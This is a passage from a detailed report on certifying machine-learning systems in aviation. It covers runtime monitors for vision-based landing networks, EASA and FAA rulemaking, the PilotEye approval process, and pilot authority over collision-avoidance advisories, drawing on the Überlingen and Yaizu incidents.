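EASA's guidance also covers monitoring a model's internal representation, the numbers it computes between receiving a picture and giving an answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) try to make these numbers understandable. Their network divides a picture into 256 squares and describes each with 384 numbers, which mean little individually. A mathematical procedure finds 512 recurring patterns and rewrites each description as a mix of at most eight of them.

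Some of the network's patterns respond to threshold markings, tarmac edges or the horizon, and others to the texture of a particular simulator. Valentin and colleagues sort them automatically, using four of the image sources in LARD 2.0. A pattern that appears about equally often in every source counts as content, and one found mainly in one or two sources counts as style. Content patterns carried about 82% of the weight in the network's answer. A certification reviewer can inspect this share, but it is less convincing as a measure of quality, because a network trained from scratch scored 80% even though its typical error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first network.

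The monitor checks whether enough of the useful patterns are present, and it needed only 34 of the 512. Given one picture with a runway and one without, it would rank them correctly 96% of the time. The monitor would therefore help if the first stage cropped the wrong part of the picture. But the test used only crops with and without the runway, so it does not show that the monitor can flag fog or an unfamiliar airport. All the images also have clear weather, so a pattern that depends on blue sky could be sorted as content.

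### When the network and the monitor fail together

The earlier figure of one undetected error in 100,000 approaches combines a network that is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 approaches with a monitor that misses 1% of those errors. It is correct only if the 1% holds for the errors the network actually makes. If the 1% was measured on errors on clear images, multiplying the two numbers assumes that whatever confuses the network doesn't affect the monitor.

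Dario and colleagues also artificially degraded their test images, which lets us check that assumption directly. The percentages in the last three columns follow from their results.

| Condition | Detector wrong | Errors the picture monitor catches | Right outputs the picture monitor rejects | Errors the internal monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% |
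| Medium blur, as through frosted glass | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% |
| Extreme brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% |
| Heavy sensor noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The internal monitor relies on the same network that fog and noise impair, so it misses most of the errors they cause. The picture monitor detects heavy fog, but it then rejects nearly all results, including correct ones. Frosted blur is the worst case for safety because it nearly doubles the detector's errors, and each monitor catches only about one in six. Real glare could have a similar effect, because a bright patch over the runway's near end can hide two corners while barely changing the picture's average brightness.

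Suppose the network makes 1,000 dangerous errors in a million approaches, half of them in glare, and the monitor misses 70% of the errors in glare but only 1% of the rest. The monitor then misses 350 errors in glare and 5 others, or about one per 2,800 approaches. That is some 35 times the rate that simple multiplication gives. If only one error in 20 came from glare, the rate would still be about one per 22,000 approaches.

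A better monitor for the same camera helps less than a source that glare cannot affect, such as satellite positioning or a radio altimeter.

### Correcting the errors in advance

Independence matters much less if engineers can find every error before the aircraft flies. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) shows how they can do this for collision avoidance. The newest collision avoidance systems choose their advice from a large table. Even a heavily reduced version of the table needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, while one current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can imitate the table in a few megabytes, but it gets some entries wrong.

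The engineers run the network on every entry and store the ones it gets wrong in a smaller table called the safety net. In flight, the computer checks the safety net first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. In a simplified system that advises climbing or descending, the networks got 97.8% of about 36 million entries right. The roughly 800,000 exceptions took up 221 of the system's 223 megabytes. A simplified system for turns needed less than 5 megabytes.

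The result is correct at every point in the original table. Real aircraft are usually between points, and the guarantee does not cover the computer's rounding to the nearest one. The full tables would also be much larger than the simplified ones.

No such table exists for the images from a landing camera. Even the 8 × 16 pixel pictures in Paul and colleagues' runway alignment system could take about 10³⁰⁸ forms if each pixel had 256 shades of grey. Safety nets therefore suit trained models that replace an existing calculation that has only a few inputs, and they offer little for models that interpret images.

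### The cost of withholding good guidance

A monitor that checks every picture has many chances to raise a false alarm, even if one approach provides only about 30 independent pictures. If the corner check falsely rejected one independent picture in 100, it would interrupt about 26% of approaches at least once. If one approach in 1,000 had a dangerous error, the check would interrupt good guidance on about 260 approaches for each dangerous one. Raising the threshold from 9 to 23 cuts the interruptions to about 0.03% of approaches, but corner errors can then be roughly 60% larger before the check reacts.

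The display can stay on after one rejected picture, since the filter can carry the estimate forward for a moment. Rejections become a problem when they persist, which is most likely in poor visibility. In Dario and colleagues' heavy-fog images, the detector was still right 71% of the time, but the picture monitor rejected nearly all of them. This is the correct behaviour for a display limited to clear days, and does little harm there. In a system meant to help crews land in fog, it would remove the guidance when they had no other view of the runway. Each needless go-around also means another approach, with another chance of error.

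### From stored images to flight

Most of these results come from synthetic images, simulations or tables. Zouzou and colleagues' 2,315 test images included some real landing footage, but apparently only about 100 images, judging by Dario and colleagues' count of the synthetic images in the same collection. Valentin, Katz and colleagues state that their method still needs validation on real images.

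Daedalean's prototype rightly withheld guidance on two approaches during flights in Florida, although it flew without its check for unfamiliar images. This shows that the mechanism can work in a real aircraft, but two cases are far too few to estimate how often it would miss an error.

Measuring how often a monitor misses the network's errors is hard in flight because those errors are rare. If the network is dangerously wrong once in 1,000 approaches, collecting the 300 errors needed to demonstrate a 1% miss rate takes 300,000 approaches, and the monitor was supposed to make that much testing unnecessary. Engineers can avoid this only by creating errors on purpose, and then they must show that these resemble the errors caused by fog, glare and unfamiliar runways.

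## Which rules apply, and has any trained system been approved?

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have approved a trained model for obstacle detection or landing. Manufacturers can still apply, because EASA and the FAA agree on terms with each applicant while they work on general rules. The best-known case is the PilotEye traffic camera, which has been going through this process for five years.

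### How the AI Act applies to aircraft

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Unlike makers of many other products, makers of cockpit equipment will not have to meet these requirements directly, because aviation already has its own regulator and approval process. Instead, Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components.

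The duty therefore falls on the Commission, which has some room to adapt the requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that this arrangement does not change aviation's existing authorities or approval procedures. A company with a landing camera applies to EASA as it would for any other equipment, and has to meet the Act's requirements only as they appear in the aviation rules.

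The July amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk products by a year, to 2 August 2028, but this has little direct effect on aircraft. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026. The amendment gives the Commission until August 2028 to put equivalent AI requirements in place for machinery, but sets no deadline for aviation. It also adds the Article 108 duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, a change that *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* treats as a narrow correction.

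The amended definition of a safety component could matter more, because it now excludes software used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or performance optimisation, unless its failure would endanger people or their health. Landing guidance would still count as a safety component even though it only assists the pilot, because EASA assumes that a wrong display could contribute to a hazardous failure. A tool that suggests a more economical cruising height probably would not count.

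### EASA's draft rules

EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They are general specifications that cover Levels 1 and 2. The part on AI assurance covers the evidence that a system works, including learning assurance. The part on human factors covers what users need, such as clear explanations, training and a workable override. The part on ethics covers issues such as fairness and public confidence. It has little relevance to a camera that detects runways, but would matter more for a system that monitors the pilots.

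A manufacturer could not get a landing camera approved under this text alone. EASA plans a second proposal that applies the general framework to each area of aviation. The public comment period on the first proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA's rulemaking system still listed that proposal as awaiting the agency's replies.

Until EASA publishes those replies, nobody outside the agency can tell which objections it accepts. Pilots and manufacturers have stated some of their concerns elsewhere. The European Cockpit Association demands that only humans make decisions, which would rule out Level 2B. Manufacturers worry about having to prove the same thing to both European and American regulators. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warned in September 2025 that separate processes could make trained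 systems too expensive to develop. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and the American avionics maker Collins Aerospace, so they have an interest in the outcome, but duplicated certification does add cost.

EASA has also surveyed aviation professionals about the ethics of AI. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, 66.7% of respondents rejected at least one of the scenarios. This figure includes people who accepted every scenario but one, so it overstates the opposition. Respondents called for strong regulation by EASA and national authorities.

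EASA has proposed extending its non-binding guidance. It released a draft of Issue 3 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. Besides Level 3 systems, the draft covers two additional techniques: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from written facts and rules. EASA had already noted in 2024 that aviation's safety requirements were pushing some applicants back towards such knowledge-based methods. Including symbolic AI makes the distinction between rule-based systems and AI less clear, since a new expert system might fall under the AI guidance even though engineers wrote all of its logic.

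### Approval before the rules exist

EASA can approve a trained system before it finishes these rules. When an aircraft has a new feature that the existing specifications do not cover, the agency writes a special condition, an extra requirement for that project. EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way. The papers are not binding, but a special condition can make their objectives mandatory for a particular applicant. EASA warns that following the guidance does not guarantee approval.

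According to the UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, EASA needed a special condition for small aeroplanes because the existing specifications had no adequate requirements for the ethics-based assessment or for explainability, which means giving people understandable information about how a system reaches its results. A company that wants to put a trained camera system in a light aircraft would thus have to meet both the ordinary small-aeroplane specifications and the special condition, and agree with EASA on how to show compliance.

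This procedure lets EASA learn from real projects, but it is slow for the first applicants, who have to help work out what counts as sufficient evidence. It also makes the requirements harder for competitors to predict.

### The limit at level C

In its 2024 paper, EASA refuses to accept trained models in items at development assurance level A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the model must also have learned from labelled examples before installation, and its assurance level may not be lowered merely because it is one part of a larger system.

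The ban on lowering the level could stop designers from building a network and an independent monitor, each to level C, instead of one item to level B. On a strict reading of EASA's limit, the network would keep the whole function's level B and so be excluded. On a looser reading, the developer could divide the function first, assign level C to each part, and then apply the full rigour of level C to the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the network must meet the "full rigor of its assigned level", which fits either reading. An applicant would have to settle this with EASA early, because the design's eligibility could depend on the answer.

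EASA's level C ceiling probably still applies. The agency did not mention any change when it announced the 2025 proposal and the 2026 concept paper, and the draft industry standard also stops at level C.

If trained models cannot be approved at level A, that limits what EASA's new draft Level 3 guidance can achieve. The draft covers operations with no human present, but in Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis, the system that guides an aircraft landing itself needs level A, so such a landing could not depend on a trained model. Level 3 approvals are more likely to start with small drones or with functions whose failure does little harm.

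### The American approach

The FAA has no equivalent of EASA's draft rules, but its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles. Existing safety methods apply unless they are clearly inadequate, and approvals should begin with low-risk uses. The FAA will at first accept only models that stay fixed after installation, which it calls "learned" rather than "learning". It warns against treating AI as a person and holds designers and developers accountable for what the AI does.

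Applicants work out the details in issue papers, documents in which the FAA records how an applicant can show that an unusual design meets the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one that the FAA approved for Collins Aerospace, where one of them works. Collins had replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. The company first gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process, along with test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a way to show compliance that applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

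Collins chose a function at level D, where a bad recommendation does little harm and the pilot decides whether to follow it. The FAA did not relax its requirements even though the network was only part of a larger piece of software.

This precedent is useful but has limited value for a landing camera. Collins had a conventional algorithm to compare the network with, so its engineers could presumably compute the right answer for any number of test cases. A developer of a landing camera needs people to mark the runway in real pictures. The approval in the issue paper also covers a method of showing compliance, not equipment for use in an aircraft.

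The newest development is cooperation between the two agencies. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reported in June that their leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight deck automation. An existing US–EU safety agreement already allows each agency to rely on the other's findings. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the agencies to apply this agreement to AI systems and run joint pilot projects. A system can benefit only if the agencies agree on what counts as evidence.

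### The missing industry standard

For ordinary software, the agencies avoid most such disagreements by accepting the same industry standard, DO-178C. A joint committee of the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on an equivalent for trained models. The planned standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

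The 2025 slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* describe its seventh draft, which covers learning assurance for aircraft and air traffic control equipment. The draft applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. Its development process is W-shaped, like EASA's. Developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for anything above level C, and it does not cover human factors or information security.

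The draft treats a trained model and the data processing it needs as a single unit, called the machine learning constituent. In a landing camera, this could be the network and the code that crops and rescales each picture, while the filter and the glide slope calculation could remain ordinary software under DO-178C. Once installed, the model also counts as software, and it is qualified if and only if it is correct, meaning that it meets agreed performance thresholds. A single wrong answer would not necessarily be a defect if the errors stay within the limits that the safety assessment allows.

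EASA worries that the draft standard will come too late to support its own rules. It also wants the standard to reflect experience from certification projects, although applicants in those projects could use a finished standard as a guide. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers work and pays too little attention to the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to write requirements for six characteristics of the model and provide evidence for each. The table applies these characteristics to a network that finds runways.

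| Characteristic | What it could mean for a runway-finding network |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely its runway edges match the marked edges in the development pictures |
| Behaviour | What it produces within its operational design domain, and outside it, for example at night |
| Expected error | How far off it is likely to be on approaches it has not seen |
| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good its output is |
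| Sensitivity | How much the runway's measured position shifts when the picture gets slightly brighter |
| Data completeness | Whether the pictures cover all the conditions in which it may operate |

The FAA's objection is fair, since a team can follow every step of a process and still train a poor network. However, measuring the finished model is not enough by itself at level C, because demonstrating the permitted failure rate on a large aeroplane would take about 300,000 approaches. Part of the evidence has to come from how the developers worked, so one standard could combine the two agencies' preferences.

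Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. A first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned a second for March 2026 and publication that June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. That date may just be a placeholder, because the group's drafts on human factors and information security have the same one. Guidance on use cases is due in June 2027, so the first users of the standard may have no worked examples. The slides also mention a second edition covering more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

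### PilotEye's five years

In December 2021, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, the approval needed to modify an existing aircraft type, for PilotEye. EASA was to validate the certificate concurrently, according to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. In April 2022, according to Daedalean, the FAA issued an issue paper and EASA issued the equivalent, a certification review item.

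Daedalean's roadmap from that period expected level C approval for traffic detection and landing guidance in 2023, and level B in 2024. It missed both dates, and level B is above EASA's ceiling. Later forecasts also proved too optimistic. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, gave early 2025 as the date for PilotEye's certification. In October 2024 EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said that the agency's framework made a first Level 1 approval possible in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In an interview published in August 2025, Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said the company was aiming for the end of the year (Scerri, 2025, *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*). According to CAPA, Soudain later said a traffic detection system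 could be certified early in 2026.

The later forecasts generally put approval within about a year, and each date passed without a known approval. People close to the process made these forecasts, which suggests that even insiders could not tell how much work remained. Another forecast of "next year" would deserve little weight without evidence of completed audits.

*Daedalean PilotEye*, published in October 2025 by the American pilots' association AOPA, gives the best evidence on the audits. Software projects usually go through four, covering planning, development, verification and the final results. Nearly four years after the application, PilotEye had passed two, and the third was due to start in summer 2025. Gouverneur said that nobody had tested the new concepts in practice before this project, and that the FAA and EASA were following each other's progress to stay aligned. This probably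 makes the first approval slower and later ones faster.

Aerospace Testing International reported in January 2026 that Destinus, a Dutch-based maker of unmanned aircraft, had bought Daedalean for about US$225 million. Destinus says that Daedalean's civil work, including pilot assistance, will continue. It also wants the technology for military uses such as navigation without satellite signals and guidance for interceptors and cruise missiles. Gouverneur became its chief military programme officer. There is no direct evidence that the sale delayed PilotEye, but military work may now compete with it for engineers.

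The magazine described Daedalean's technology as certified, but it named no certificate. AOPA had written only three months earlier that no safety-critical AI had been certified in civil aviation. Gouverneur had said that approval would mean "practically writing history", so the company would almost certainly have announced it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* also treats approval for safety-critical roles as a future step.

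### Did an overrun alert get there first?

Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first AI applications might appear in runway overrun alerts, followed by traffic detection, within 12 months, so EASA did not always expect a camera to be first. A trained model is plausible for overrun alerts because it needs only a few inputs, which makes it far easier to test than one that interprets images.

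In July 2026, AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) reported that EASA had approved an overrun alerting system that Brazil's regulator had already certified. The approval is not evidence that EASA has accepted a trained model, because AIN does not mention one, and its phrase "predictive algorithms" could equally describe a hand-written calculation of the stopping distance.

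A supplier could use a small neural network in an overrun alert without advertising it, and news coverage of the approval might not mention the network. Makers of camera systems sell them as AI, so the conclusion that no trained system has been approved is more certain for cameras than for overrun alerts.

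## When the warning and the pilot disagree, who decides?

Legally, the pilot in command decides. ICAO's Annex 2, the international rules of the air, gives this pilot final authority over the aircraft, and responsibility for it whether or not they are handling the controls. The European rules of the air, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012), contain the same provision on authority. In the US, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft as well as its final authority.

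The pilot in command may also break rules in an emergency. The US text allows this when an in-flight emergency requires immediate action, and only as far as the emergency requires. Annex 2, as quoted in The Wise Pilot's *Pilot-In-Command Responsibilities*, allows it where it is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety".

The same rulebooks nevertheless require pilots to obey one machine, the collision avoidance system. Britain kept the European rules when it left the EU, and UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* lists the duties of a pilot who receives a resolution advisory from the system. The pilot must follow it immediately, even against a controller's instruction, "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". The pilot must also not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, a duty with no exception.

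A neighbouring rule, UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, reconciles this with the pilot's final authority. It keeps the pilot responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on resolution advisories. Following the advisory is thus the normal way to exercise that authority, and a pilot who departs from it needs a reason. The FAA stated in a 2001 circular that a crew that does not respond to an advisory effectively takes responsibility for the safety of the flight.

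### Why one pilot's disobedience defeats the system

The collision avoidance system on airliners, TCAS II, needs no equipment on the ground. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It calculates their distance from the delay in the reply and finds their bearing with a directional antenna. Every second, the computer recalculates the time left until the two aircraft are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it announces "traffic, traffic" when 48 seconds remain. This traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre. If the two are still going to pass too close, a resolution advisory follows at 35 seconds.

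When both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The manoeuvres are always vertical. The design assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds, changes the flight path with a gentle acceleration of a quarter of a g, and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute.

After five seconds to react and about three to build up speed, the aircraft has some 27 seconds at the full rate and climbs or descends roughly 700 feet. If the other crew do the same in the opposite direction, the vertical gap grows by about 1,400 feet. If they ignore their advisory and stay level, it grows by about 700 feet. If they go against their advisory and move in the same direction at the same rate, it doesn't grow.

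The right manoeuvre depends on what the other crew are about to do, which a pilot cannot see and has no time to ask, so better judgement does not solve this problem. The advisory is the only information in the cockpit that takes the other crew's instruction into account. The rule about which side of the road to drive on is similar, because a driver who chooses the other side can cause a crash even with good reasons.

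### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the worst failure of this kind. On a dark, clear night, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board was flying west towards Barcelona at about 36,000 feet. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north towards Brussels at the same height. Their paths crossed near Überlingen, on Lake Constance.

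A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, and he was working at two stations on two radio frequencies. Because of maintenance, his screen no longer displayed conflict alerts and the direct telephone lines were out of service. A controller in Karlsruhe got a conflict alert about two minutes before the collision and tried to phone Zurich but could not get through. The Zurich controller acted 43 seconds before the collision, but he would have had to act at least 103 seconds before it to keep the aircraft properly separated.

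Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit. The captain was flying from the left seat while an instructor supervised him from the right. The operator's documents listed the captain as the commander, but the aviation ministry's listed the instructor. The investigators concluded that the instructor was in command.

The table combines the investigators' account with the cockpit recordings in the appendices that BFU published.

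| Seconds before collision | Nautical miles apart | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 | "Traffic, traffic" | "Traffic, traffic"; the copilot has just left his seat for the lavatory |
| 43 | 8.5 | The controller instructs the crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic; the instructor orders the descent before the message ends | Level flight |
| 36 | 7.1 | "Climb, climb", just as the captain pushes the control column forward | "Descend, descend"; the captain, alone at the controls, switches off the autopilot within two seconds and descends |
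| 33 | 6.5 | A copilot with no duties on this flight, sitting behind, remarks that the system says "climb"; the instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | Descending |
| 30 | 5.9 | The captain pulls back briefly, and the descent stops getting steeper | Descending |
| 29 | 5.7 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the instructor acknowledges it | Descending |
| 27 | 5.3 | The captain pushes forward again, and the descent passes 2,000 feet per minute | The copilot, still out of his seat, sees the other aircraft |
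| 22 | 4.3 | Descending | "Increase descent"; the captain complies |
| 19 | 3.7 | The controller reports the traffic to the right, but it is on the left | Descending |
| 13 | 2.5 | Descending | The crew report their descent by radio, but the controller is busy with another aircraft and does not notice |
| 8 | 1.5 | "Increase climb"; the copilot behind points this out again, and the descent continues | Descending |
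| 5 | 1.0 | The captain starts to pull back | Descending |
| 2 | 0.4 | Still descending | The captain pushes the column fully forward |
| 0 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people die | |

If the Tupolev's crew had ignored both the controller and their collision-avoidance system and stayed level, the Boeing would have passed roughly 700 feet below them, even at the gentler descent rate of its first advisory.

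BFU believes that the crew would have followed the advisory if the controller had not spoken first. His instruction began seven seconds before the advisory, and they were already acting on it when the advisory came. His second call seemed to confirm their decision. Their manual gave them little reason to reconsider. One chapter called the controller's instructions the most important means of avoiding a collision, and a table described the response to "climb" as a recommendation, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory. The crew had trained on the system in the classroom and aboard a parked aircraft but, unlike the Boeing's pilots, never in a simulator. According to their airline, they had never received a real advisory.

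The system can reverse its instructions when a crew do the opposite of what it advised, but only under strict conditions. One is that the aircraft that was higher must already be more than 100 feet below the other. The Tupolev and the Boeing were less than 100 feet apart in height as they descended, so the system did not reverse its instructions. The designers made the conditions strict because pilots would lose trust in instructions that kept changing direction.

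BFU's mandate excludes assigning blame, which the courts took up later. Its report named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the crew's manoeuvre against the advisory, and traced the second partly to the rules. ICAO's procedures at the time let pilots exercise their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a traffic conflict. BFU considered that freedom incompatible with the collision avoidance system, because the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". That is convincing for two aircraft converging at night in cruise, but less so as a general statement, because a pilot may know about a failed engine or a mountain below that the system does not take into account. The exception for the aircraft's own safety covers those cases.

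### A warning from Japan

Much the same thing had happened seventeen months earlier. SKYbrary's *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), a bulletin from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes how a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 climbed towards the path of a DC-10 of the same airline on 31 January 2001. The controller instructed the 747 to descend just as its crew received an advisory to climb. The DC-10's crew followed an advisory to descend.

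The 747's captain could see the DC-10's contrail, judged descending would work, and assumed the controller had taken all the traffic into account. The controllers had confused the two aircraft, according to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission. Both jets descended towards each other for about half a minute in excellent visibility, with each crew able to see the other plane. At the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747 dived beneath them.

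EUROCONTROL estimates that the vertical gap was 130 feet (about 40 metres), although early press reports put it at only 10 metres. The 747's dive injured 100 people on board, nine of them seriously. If the 747 had followed its advisory, it would have been at about 37,800 feet when the two aircraft passed, some 2,000 feet above the DC-10. The investigators found that pilots can hardly judge another aircraft's motion by eye at high speed and high altitude until it is very close.

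Fullbrook (2002) reported that the commission wanted international rules to put the system's instructions above the controller's. The commission adopted its report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision, and the BFU made the same recommendation that October. ICAO then amended its procedures. That amendment introduced the duty, now in the European rules, to follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

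The new rules also narrowed the exceptions. In 2000, German guidance let a pilot disregard an advisory after identifying the other aircraft visually and deciding no change of path was needed, and the FAA's 2001 circular had a similar exception. EUROCONTROL now advises pilots to follow the advisory even if they believe they have the traffic in sight. This seems right, given what the 747's captain saw and concluded.

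Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict, and stops being responsible for separating it from aircraft that the manoeuvre affects. These rules depend on the pilot's report, which at Überlingen came 23 seconds after the advisory and which nobody on the ground took in. BFU therefore asked ICAO to develop automatic transmission of advisories to controllers. The 747's collision-avoidance software could not reverse an advisory in such a situation, but version 7.1, which is now mandatory in Europe, can.

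### Washington, 29 January 2025

Near the ground, the system gives pilots no orders to manoeuvre, because an order to descend could send the aircraft into the ground. NTSB (2026), the US accident investigator, gives the limits as 900 feet above the ground when descending and 1,100 feet when climbing. Below those heights, the crew get at most a traffic advisory.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Washington's Reagan airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac, half a mile from the airport. All 67 people aboard both aircraft died. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to failures in airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. The jet's collision-avoidance system worked as designed, giving the crew a "traffic,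 traffic" alert about 20 seconds before the impact but no resolution advisory.

The helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting. Its crew wore night vision goggles and believed they had the jet in sight, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, but they were flying above the route's published altitude. About two minutes before the collision, they missed the word "circling" in a message about the jet because of poor reception, although they did hear which runway it was heading for, according to NTSB (2026). Later, a blocked transmission kept them from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet.

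No rule required either crew to obey a machine here. Both had full authority but lacked the information to use it. The accident also weakens the idea that a pilot's own eyes can dependably replace an advisory, because a crew misjudged traffic that they believed they could see, as in Japan. Newer collision avoidance software might have helped. Niles writes in *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops* that ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, would have given the jet's crew about eight seconds to react instead of about one.

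### What each kind of advice requires

The duty to obey is much weaker for warnings other than resolution advisories. European air operations rules require the crew to take corrective action immediately after a terrain warning, but the rules leave the details to the airline. The rest depends mostly on manufacturers' and airlines' procedures.

| Advice | Required response | Permitted exceptions | Source of the rule |
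|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution advisory | Follow it immediately, even against a controller; never manoeuvre the opposite way | Following it would endanger the aircraft | Rules of the air, based on ICAO's |
| Terrain warning ("pull up") | Climb away immediately; takes priority over a resolution advisory | Airlines commonly let crews continue in daylight if they can clearly see that there is no hazard | European air operations rules; airline procedures |
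| Overrun alert | Usually go around if still in the air; full braking and reverse thrust on the ground | Captain's judgement | Airline and manufacturer procedures |
| Surface alert (traffic on the runway) | Likely to be a go-around or a rejected take-off, depending on the phase of flight | Captain's judgement | Procedures to come with the equipment, which the FAA had not approved by July 2026 |
| Displayed visual guidance | None; the pilot compares it with the view outside and may disregard it | Not needed | Limits in the equipment's approved manual |

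Giving terrain warnings priority over traffic warnings is an old principle that even the Tupolev's manual contained. It makes sense because the ground, unlike another aircraft, cannot move out of the way.

Crews have the strictest duty to follow an instruction when they have the least time and independent information, and when following a mistaken one does little harm. They have the most freedom to disregard displayed guidance, as long as the pilot can see the runway.

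### Accountability at each AI level

The systems that pilots must obey all follow written rules, so none has an EASA AI level. For trained models, by contrast, EASA starts by assuming that the human must be able to refuse to follow them.

At Level 1, the pilot in command remains accountable for the flight, meaning they must answer for its outcome. EASA takes the same view of Level 2, because the human can still intervene in every action. More depends on that reasoning at Level 2B than at 2A, because the pilot then has only partial authority but is still fully accountable. The agency's 2024 paper lists managing shared authority among the main challenges that trained models raise.

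Responsibility at Level 3 is unsettled. EASA's September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators suggests that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision "in the case of advanced automation", but it does not answer the question. The question is difficult at Level 3B because no human can intervene, so accountability cannot depend on someone having had the chance to.

For the levels with a human in charge, EASA concedes that placing someone "in the loop" is not enough. Its framework calls for a workable role, with alerts, training, clear responsibility, a way to override the system and a way to recover after something goes wrong. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal conditions, which is probably the most useful question on its list.

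The draft rules of November 2025 respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it. For aviation, the Commission only has to take these requirements into account, so the rules for cockpits may differ.

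Suppose a manufacturer replaced the collision avoidance tables with a neural network, which researchers have already tried in simplified form. The network would only suggest a manoeuvre for the pilot to fly, which looks like Level 1B, with full human authority. But the rules of the air would still oblige the pilot to follow the suggestion. The right to disregard an output and the duty to obey it can't both apply in full, so the regulator would have to choose. The Überlingen collision suggests keeping the duty, provided that the network is at least as reliable as the tables.

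### Does a pilot who cannot check the output really decide?

The case against EASA's position on Level 2 is that a pilot needs some reason to think a system is right or wrong to decide whether to follow or override it. If finding that reason takes longer than the situation allows, the pilot can only accept or reject the output blindly. Having an override button then makes the pilot accountable for a decision that the network made.

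The evidence from Überlingen supports this argument. Several experienced airmen had 36 seconds to resolve a contradiction between two sources and did not, although one of them raised it twice. A pilot at 200 feet on an automatic landing has about fifteen seconds, and there may be no contradiction to notice.

Defenders of human oversight can answer that the system should explain its output. This works when the pilot can read the explanation quickly and compare it with something the network did not produce. On a clear day, the runway outline on Daedalean's display meets both conditions, because the pilot can see at a glance whether it fits. But if the network has locked on to the parallel runway, the outline will fit that one equally well, and the pilot needs to know which runway should be on the left. In fog, the outline is no help if neither the camera nor the pilot can see the runway. A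 list of the image features that influenced the network would help an engineer after the flight, but no pilot could use it in fifteen seconds.

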